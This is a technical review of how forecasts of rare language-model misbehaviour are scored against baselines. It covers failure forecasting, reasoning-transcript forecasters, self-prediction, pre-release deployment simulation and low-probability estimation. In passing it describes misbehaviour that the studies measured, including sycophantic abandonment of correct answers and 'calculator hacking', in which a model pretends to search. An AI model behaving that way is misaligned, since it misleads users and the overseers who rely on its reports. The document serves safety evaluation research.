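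The −0.02 may be noise, since it comes from a gap of only 0.003 in Brier score. If the model's forecasts typically differ from the training frequency by 15 percentage points, the gap has a standard error of about 0.006, even with 426 independent cases. But the cases are related, since six of the nine test datasets are versions of one collection of chat conversations. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues found that resampling whole failure modes instead of single cases made their intervals about three times as wide. The 0.05 for the model trained on outcomes could also be noise.

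The model trained on its own reasoning also learned from a distorted sample. For each training case, the researchers had Inkling reason its way to a forecast up to 20 times, and kept the best attempt only if its Brier score was below 0.25. A constant forecast of 50% scores exactly 0.25, so an attempt could be kept only if it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. A forecast of 40% could therefore be kept if the event didn't happen but was discarded if it did, even though 40% was well above the frequency of events in the training data. Inkling tended to forecast too low, so events made up only 12% of the examples kept. A constant forecast of 12% would score 0.184 on the test set. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the experiment a poor test of whether training on reasoning helps.

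### Which datasets and which failures

The failure-mode frequency has a ROC area of 0.713, higher than that of any language model Chen and colleagues prompted without extra signals (0.48 to 0.65). But it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, so a developer can't use it to find out which dataset is dangerous. Chen and colleagues point this out and report the ROC area within groups.

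| Forecaster | All cases | Within a failure mode | Within a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-mode frequency | 0.713 | 0.500 | 0.824 |
| The same, plus the model's earlier rate | 0.736 | 0.700 | 0.841 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.797 | 0.792 | 0.841 |

(The decomposed forecaster has 0.797 here instead of 0.801 because this version was fitted to slightly less data.) Reading the dataset clearly helps in choosing between datasets, but it doesn't help a developer who has already chosen one see which failures to look out for. Past frequencies and the model's earlier answers rank those failures just as well.

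A developer who has already fine-tuned weaker models on the same data could use a stronger baseline, the share of those models in which the failure mode became more common. The majority vote rounds this share to 0 or 1. If five of twelve models got worse, it gives the same forecast of 0 as if none had, and the Brier score penalises this overconfidence. In the training cases, replacing the overall mean with the average outcome for each combination of dataset and failure mode reduces squared error by 41%. This exaggerates what the share would achieve on new models, because the averages were calculated from the same cases. But it suggests that the unrounded share, suitably smoothed, would be harder to beat than any of the seven baselines.

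Changes in the base rate can also make a forecaster seem to improve. Chen and colleagues checked whether their result depended on very small shifts in behaviour by counting only shifts of at least two percentage points as events. The decomposed forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.134 to 0.118. But the stricter rule also reduced the number of events from 95 to 81, which lowered the oracle constant's score from 0.173 to 0.154. The forecaster's skill against the oracle constant is 0.23 under both rules, so the result is robust, as Chen and colleagues say, but the forecasts did not get better.

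Scores on different subsets are just as hard to compare. In a test of how many training examples to show the forecaster, GPT-5.6 Sol, without any extra signals, scored 0.083 on 136 of the cases, which looks better than any Brier score in the table. But those cases come from two datasets, one of them a harmless set of health questions, so events are probably rarer among them. If 9% of them were events, a constant forecast of 9% would score about the same.

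### Forecasting from one transcript

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models called *Behavior Forecasters* to read one such transcript and predict either how often the reasoning model would repeat its answer in other runs, or how much less often it would give that answer if a certain part of the prompt were removed. An overseer could use these forecasts to decide which answers need checking, although neither outcome is misbehaviour in itself. The researchers measured the outcomes by running the model ten times on each prompt and ten times on each shortened version.

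They report two kinds of correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and compare the Behavior Forecasters with two large language models that read the same transcripts without task-specific training. Their no-skill baseline is a random forecast, which has a correlation of zero. The last column gives the square of the ordinary correlation.

| Task and forecaster | Rank correlation | Correlation | Squared |
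|---|---|---|---|
| Removing part of the prompt: Behavior Forecaster | 0.731 | 0.931 | 0.87 |
| Removing part of the prompt: GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.890 | 0.79 |
| Removing part of the prompt: Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.888 | 0.79 |
| Repeating the answer: Behavior Forecaster | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.44 |
| Repeating the answer: GPT-5.4 | 0.305 | 0.359 | 0.13 |
| Repeating the answer: Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.308 | 0.537 | 0.29 |

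Levy and colleagues do not report squared or absolute errors, a comparison with a constant forecast, or the distribution of outcomes. The target for removed parts is probably sparse. Of the 16,320 test outcomes, 11,740 come from 81 logic puzzles with about 145 removable statements each, and a typical puzzle probably depends on only a few of them. Always forecasting zero might therefore give a lower absolute error than some of the forecasters in the table.

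The squared correlations nevertheless show that the forecasts are informative. With the best correction of scale and offset, the Behavior Forecaster's squared error would be 87% lower than the mean forecast's on removed parts and 44% lower on repeated answers. The Behavior Forecaster probably needs little correction, because its training losses reward forecasting the mean. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not trained on the outcomes and could need much more, so their uncorrected skill could be anywhere below their squared correlations.

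As with explanations of rare features, rank correlation can make a good forecaster look mediocre. On the logic puzzles, the Behavior Forecaster's rank correlation is 0.668 although its ordinary correlation is 0.967. If a share $p$ of the outcomes are 1 and the rest are 0, a forecaster who ranks every 1 above every 0, but gives each case a slightly different number, has a rank correlation of only about

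$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

which is 0.38 when $p$ is 5%.

Pooling the datasets also hid a simple baseline that works well on one of them. This baseline, one of those used for repeated answers, is the probability that the reasoning model assigned to the words of its answer. Its correlation with the outcomes was only 0.118 over all three datasets. On FEVEROUS, a dataset of factual claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia, it was 0.489, against 0.517 for the Behavior Forecaster. It was close to zero on the other two, so the Behavior Forecaster is still the better choice if a single method is needed for all three datasets.

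Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning contains information about future behaviour that an ordinary reader misses. The natural baseline for this claim is a forecaster trained the same way but without the reasoning. For repeated answers, removing the reasoning lowers the correlation from 0.649 to 0.251, which is good evidence for the claim. For removed parts of the prompt, it lowers the correlation only from 0.925 to 0.909, so the forecaster does nearly as well with just the prompt and the answer. Each figure comes from a single training run.

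### Asking a model about itself

Asking a model what it would do would take much less work than testing it. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had models predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. Their baseline always gives the most common response to that type of question, and they counted a model as failing if it did no better. For each type of question, this baseline is the constant forecast with the highest accuracy. If a model refuses 95% of a certain kind of request, always predicting "I would refuse" is right 95% of the time and requires no self-knowledge.

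A model that beats this baseline must have some information about the individual questions, but another model might have it too. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with twelve models and model settings on nine evaluations. They divided each evaluation into conditions and asked each model to predict its own rate of a behaviour in each condition. In a sycophancy test, for example, a condition is a school or university subject, and the rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user objects.

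| Forecast of a model's rates | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its own report, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its report about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its own report after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its report about AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' reports about themselves, after seeing them | 0.35 |
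| Average measured rates of other models | 0.53 |

After seeing the test questions, the models did about as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about themselves (the difference was 0.03, with an interval that included zero). Their answers also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27). The models' predictions about themselves therefore seem to rely mostly on general knowledge about AI systems.

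The average behaviour of other models is by far the best forecast in the table, but a self-report that is less accurate may still add information. Blandfort and Pawar use the average to estimate how much of each behaviour is peculiar to one model, not as a baseline that self-reports must beat. That share is about 4% for a test of capability, where models find the same subjects hard, so self-knowledge could hardly show up there. It is as high as 97% for tests of whether agents follow a company's policies. When the researchers allowed for the other models' behaviour, self-reports made after seeing the questions still had a correlation of 0.12 with what remained (interval 0.05 to 0.20). This correlation could come from reading the questions well rather than from self-knowledge.

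Many models reported a rate of 0% for every condition. Correlation is undefined for a constant forecast, and Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can identify the conditions in which it misbehaves most. But 0% is a good estimate for a model that misbehaves in one run in 1,000, even though its correlation is scored as zero.

In this study, though, the reports were usually bad estimates. The models' reports from a description were on average 19 percentage points too low, a bias that correlation doesn't measure. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 20 points between conditions, this bias subtracts (19/20)², or 0.90, from the skill score in Murphy's formula, while a correlation of 0.04 can add at most 0.002. Recalibration could remove the bias, but only for behaviours that someone has already measured. The study also left out cases where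 a model's behaviour hardly varied between conditions, so it offers little evidence about the rarest misbehaviour.

### Forecasts before a release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automated grader to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. These targets are very sparse. After GPT-5.4's release, for example, the grader found extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies and harassment in 63.4.

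The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 would have a lower mean log loss than a last-value forecast, which uses the previous model's rates. The results did not support it. The simulation's forecasts were better in 11 of the 20 categories, but their mean log loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66).

The simulation predicted better than the last value in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues see this as a partial explanation, since many rates hardly changed. But as with outbreaks of war, it would be fairer to select cases by something known beforehand, such as whether the simulation predicted a large change.

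Log loss also gives the common categories most of the weight. If the true rate is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, and both are small, the forecast's expected log loss exceeds that of a perfect forecast by about

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} - p + q$$

Forecasting half of the true rate adds $0.19p$ to the expected loss, so the same mistake adds 14 times as much for harassment as for extremism. The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and there were 35.2. By the formula, this error alone adds 3.7 nats per 100,000 replies to the mean loss over 20 categories, which is more than the simulation's disadvantage of 3.2. The last-value forecast may have missed some of the increase too.

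The paper lists the rates of nine categories of disallowed content for three releases, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives the formula's results for these rates, averaged over the categories, in nats per 100,000 replies. The last column uses the previous model's real rate multiplied by the change the simulation showed between the two models.

| New model | Last value | Simulation | Last value with simulated change |
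|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| All three | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

Neither the last value nor the simulation is reliably better. The last value did badly for GPT-5.1, when the rates of several categories at least doubled, and the simulation did badly for GPT-5.2. Combining them seems promising because the simulation can be wrong about the level of a rate but right about its change. For instance, it put GPT-5.2's harassment rate at 37.6 when the real rate had been 56.0. But there are only 27 outcomes, which are related, and a combination chosen after seeing them needs to be tested on later releases.

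The evidence for the simulation is stronger when it is used to forecast direction. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, were right in 7. Always forecasting an increase would have been right in 8. That forecast is an oracle constant, so the tests' one-case shortfall is only weak evidence against them, but the simulation was right in four more cases than the constant.

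A mistake in the reference forecast nearly changed the main result. The registered rate of fabricated facts for the previous model was 74 per 100,000, but the correct figure was 267.7. With the wrong figure, the simulation had a lower mean log loss than the reference forecast, though the difference was not significant. Williams and colleagues found the error after seeing the outcomes and corrected it, even though this made their method look worse.

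## Estimating failure probabilities too small to sample

An evaluator with 100,000 replies can count misbehaviour that occurs in five of them. If it occurs once in ten million replies, the sample will contain no cases 99% of the time, and the evaluator then can't distinguish the model from one that misbehaves once in a trillion replies. At a billion replies a day, the first model misbehaves about 100 times a day and the second about once in three years.

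### The task and the methods

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a version of this problem with known answers, which they call *low probability estimation*. The task is to estimate how often a random string from a given source makes a model output a given token. They used eight sources, such as hexadecimal characters, Python code and English words, with strings of 21 to 34 tokens. The three language models were small, with one, two and four layers, and always output the most likely next token.

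To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings from each source. They then picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. An estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. If the true probabilities are spread evenly on a log scale, simple counting gives an estimate of zero for about 94% of the tokens.

Two of their methods use *importance sampling*, which draws strings from a new source where the rare output is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose one string in ten million triggers the output, and the new source makes each of those strings 100,000 times as common. About 655 of 65,536 samples will then trigger it. Counting each as 1/100,000 of a case and dividing the total by 65,536 recovers the true probability of 10⁻⁷. ITGIS builds the new source by making tokens that favor the output more common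 at each position independently. MHIS takes a random walk through the strings, changing one token at a time. Both methods give an estimate of zero if they never find a string that triggers the output.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same principle to whole answers. It samples from a version of the model steered to be unsafe, and with 500 samples it can estimate a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that a given query leads to a harmful answer. 500 samples from the original model would include no harmful answer 95% of the time.

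The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal values on ordinary strings, without having to find a string that produces the target token. The simpler one (GLD) measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each string, fits a normal distribution to these gaps, and estimates the failure probability from its tail. The other (QLD) splits each string's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different strings. This turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

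### Why squared error fails

Every true probability in this test is at most 10⁻⁵, so an estimate of zero, or any other constant up to 10⁻⁵, never has a squared error above 10⁻¹⁰. All these estimates look excellent by squared error, though they may be wrong by a factor of thousands.

Skill scores still have this problem. When probabilities are spread evenly on a log scale, the tokens with probabilities above 10⁻⁶ are a quarter of the total but contribute 99% of the squared error of always estimating zero. A method that got those tokens exactly right and estimated zero for the rest would have a skill of 0.99 against the best constant, even though it gave the same estimate for three quarters of the tokens.

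Wu and Hilton instead use the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability $p$ and the estimate $q$:

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

The loss is zero for a correct estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high, 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. These values are the same whether the true probability is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹.

### The best constant under a ratio loss

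If a method gives the same estimate $q$ for every token, and the true probabilities have the mean $\bar p$, its average loss is

$$\frac{\bar p}{q} + \ln q - \text{mean of } \ln p - 1$$

The derivative with respect to $q$ is $1/q - \bar p/q^2$, which is zero when $q = \bar p$. The best constant is therefore the arithmetic mean, as it must be for any loss of the form in Savage's theorem (here $\phi(y) = -\ln y$). Its score is

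$$\ln \bar p - \text{mean of } \ln p = \ln \frac{\text{arithmetic mean}}{\text{geometric mean}}$$

For probabilities spread evenly on a log scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, the arithmetic mean is about 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ and the geometric mean is 10⁻⁷. The best constant forecast scores the natural log of the ratio of these means, ln 10.9 ≈ 2.4, so a method has to score below 2.4 to show that it distinguishes between tokens.

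Wu and Hilton also report the squared error of the logarithm, $(\ln p - \ln q)^2$. The best constant forecast under this loss is the geometric mean of the target probabilities, because the mean of their logarithms minimises the squared error.

| Constant estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Squared log error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ (Laplace's rule after 65,536 runs without a case) | 4.1 | 32.3 |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ (arithmetic mean) | 2.4 | 12.8 |
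| 10⁻⁷ (geometric mean) | 9.9 | 7.1 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

An evaluator who used the geometric mean as the reference under Itakura–Saito loss would give the arithmetic mean a skill of 0.76, even though the arithmetic mean is also just a constant forecast.

Squared log error is not proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks the probability of a failure is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. Her overall probability of a failure on the next run is 5 × 10⁻⁶, but she gets the best expected score by forecasting 10⁻⁷, which is 50 times lower. Under Itakura–Saito loss, she gets the best expected score by forecasting 5 × 10⁻⁶.

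Both means are oracle constants because they are calculated from the true probabilities. The mean of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ gives the baseline less of an unfair advantage than usual, because the researchers chose the range of probabilities. Anyone who knew that range and guessed that the tokens were spread evenly across it could have calculated this mean beforehand.

### How the methods compare with the constant

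The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight sources, with the skill against the constant in brackets.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal fit (GLD) | 2.36 (0.05) | 2.50 (0.03) | 2.48 (0.05) |
| Recombined activations (QLD) | 1.70 (0.32) | 2.09 (0.19) | 2.16 (0.18) |
| Independent-token sampling (ITGIS) | 1.37 (0.45) | 1.70 (0.35) | 1.92 (0.27) |
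| Random-walk sampling (MHIS) | 1.55 (0.38) | 1.65 (0.36) | 1.48 (0.44) |

The measured constants are close to the theoretical 2.4. Importance sampling does best, and the normal fit hardly improves on the constant. Under squared log error on the four-layer model, random-walk sampling scores 2.8, a typical error of a factor of about 5, and the constant scores 7.0, a factor of about 14.

These are not the methods' raw estimates, many of which are zero and would make the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton replace each estimate $x$ with

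$$ax^c + b$$

and choose $a$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise the loss for each method and source. (The normal fit has a similar correction built into its formula.) They score each token with a correction fitted to the others, so no token's own probability affects its estimate.

After the correction, a method can hardly score worse than the constant. If $a$ is 0, every estimate becomes $b$, so even a method with no information can match the constant, apart from a little overfitting. The normal fit scored worse than the constant in only 2 of 24 combinations of model and source, and the other methods never did. The skills in the table, like those of a recalibrated forecast, therefore show that the estimates contain information about which tokens are rarer. They don't show that the uncorrected estimates can be trusted, and a developer would need to know the true probabilities of hundreds of similar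 failures to make the same correction.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation despite its lower scores, because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but estimating that output's probability is easy if one treats the hash as random.

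### Estimates of zero and the cost of underestimating

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the correction because it needs the true probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero, the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*:

$$p^{\alpha-2-\gamma}\int_p^q \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ limits the penalty for an estimate of zero. A larger $\alpha$ penalizes underestimates more relative to overestimates, and $\gamma$ gives rarer events extra weight. With $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ at 0, setting $\alpha$ to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 1.5 gives a loss of 2.96 for both an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low.

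Parulekar and Liu also introduce GA-AMLS, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with 2,000 sets of activations, keeps the 40% that come closest to producing the target token, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves the copies at random. It repeats this until the activations produce the token, then multiplies the fractions kept in each round to estimate the probability. For a probability of 10⁻⁷, this takes about 18 rounds, since 0.4¹⁸ is roughly 10⁻⁷. The random moves follow a distribution fitted to ordinary activations, so the estimate depends on how well that distribution fits in the tails.

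They compared the methods without any correction but reported no constant baseline. It can be calculated, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $q$ is

$$p^{\alpha-2-\gamma}\,\frac{q-p}{(q+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}$$

For a constant estimate, the denominator is the same for every token and cancels when the sum is set to zero. The best constant is therefore a weighted mean of the true probabilities, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$:

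$$q = \frac{\sum p_i^{\alpha-1-\gamma}}{\sum p_i^{\alpha-2-\gamma}}$$

When $\gamma = 0$, setting $\alpha = 2$ gives the arithmetic mean. For the evenly spread probabilities, $\alpha = 1.5$ gives 10⁻⁷, which is also the geometric mean. The table shows the calculated scores of these constants, and of always estimating zero, alongside the published averages for one, two and four layers.

| Method, without correction | $\alpha = 1.5$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
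|---|---|---|
| Best constant (calculated) | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,550 |
| Recombined activations | 67 / 54 / 47 | 7.9 / 2,020 / 857 |
| Independent-token sampling | 225 / 443 / 707 | 84,000 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Random-walk sampling | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| Always zero (calculated) | 720 | 3.3 million |

GA-AMLS does best when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, though it only slightly outperforms recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized more, recombination does much better, because it tends to overestimate and so makes fewer of the most heavily penalized errors. Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of method should depend on which errors matter in a given use.

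But a constant has a better average than every method under both settings, and this does not depend on the even spread. At an $\alpha$ of 1.5, a constant of 10⁻⁷ is never wrong by more than a factor of 100 in this range, so it can't score above 16.2, while the lowest average for any method is 17.3. At an $\alpha$ of 2, no method scored below 3.1 on any combination of model and source, while Wu and Hilton's constant never scored above 3.0 on the same benchmark. At an $\alpha$ of 1.5, independent-token sampling on the four-layer model was about as bad as always estimating zero.

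The raw estimates still contain information, as the corrected results show. A few severe underestimates can dominate an average, especially when $\alpha$ is 2. The hexadecimal strings alone account for about 90% of the 2,020 for recombination. The constant avoids such errors because it lies in the middle of a range the researchers already knew, but a developer facing an unfamiliar failure may not know whether its probability is nearer 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻²⁰.

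Parulekar and Liu describe their loss as proper, which is true of the integral. But the weight in front depends on the true probability, so a forecaster who is unsure of that probability can score better by misstating her belief. When $\alpha$ is 1.5, the forecaster who was undecided between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ again scores best by reporting 10⁻⁷ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁶. When $\gamma$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 2, the weight is 1 and the problem disappears. This is a good reason to keep the Itakura–Saito setting as the main measure, with a small $\varepsilon$ if some estimates are zero.

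The true probabilities are estimated from measured frequencies, which are uncertain for rare tokens. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of 48% of the true probability. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest occurrences, GA-AMLS no longer consistently beat recombination at an $\alpha$ of 1.5, but it stayed ahead when they gave rarer tokens extra weight. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long to run as recombination.

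### Extrapolating to deployment

In these tests the model's output was a single token and the inputs were random strings. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies more realistic failures, such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals. It starts from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the behaviour in response. A few unusual queries often account for most of the risk, and a small test may contain none of them.

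The *Gumbel-tail method* extrapolates from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. It assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The tenfold increase in queries has reduced the negative base-10 logarithm by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the power law, each further tenfold increase reduces it by the same proportion, so the riskiest query in 10,000 should have a probability of about 10⁻⁴·⁵, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 10⁻³·⁴.

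Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 chemical and biological topics, and used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for large sets. Their baseline was a *log-normal* method, which fits a bell curve to all the test queries instead of only the riskiest ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
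|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among all the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure if each query runs once | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query is risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 10⁻⁵ probability of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest failure probability in 34% of its forecasts, and the log-normal method did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they may persuade a developer that a model is safe.

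The log-normal method is a weak baseline, at least for the second quantity. Jones and colleagues made those forecasts only when the true share was below one over the number of queries in the test. They probably measured the true share on all 100,000 queries, in which case it must lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 for a test of 1,000 queries. A constant forecast of 1 in 10,000 would never be wrong by more than one order of magnitude, and its average error would be 0.5 orders of magnitude if the shares were spread evenly on a log scale. The Gumbel-tail method's error was 0.76, and the log-normal method's was 4.0, which is twice the width of the range.

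The constant forecast was chosen using the range, which gives it an advantage, so this comparison doesn't show that the extrapolation is useless. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from 1,000 random test sets, the Gumbel-tail method's error fell to 0.37, which suggests that much of its error comes from relying on ten queries. But its large lead over the log-normal method is not good evidence that its forecasts can distinguish rarer behaviours from more common ones.

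A natural baseline for the highest elicitation probability is a last-value forecast, which assumes that no query in deployment will be riskier than the riskiest one in the test. This forecast would usually be too low, and comparing its error with the extrapolation's error of 1.7 would show how much the extrapolation adds. Jones and colleagues do not report this baseline. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half, but without the base rate, readers cannot tell whether always giving the same answer would have done as well.

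A test of *red-teaming*, the search for inputs that make a model fail, does include a base rate. The task was to predict which of two models would find the riskiest query within a fixed budget, a weaker model that could write many queries or a better one that could write fewer. The forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common answer. They were right in 79% of the settings where the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, but the test gives no base rate for those settings.

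These forecasts all extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, and the test queries come from the same distribution as the later ones. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but could not check this. Users who adapt their queries to a model's weaknesses would also change the distribution.
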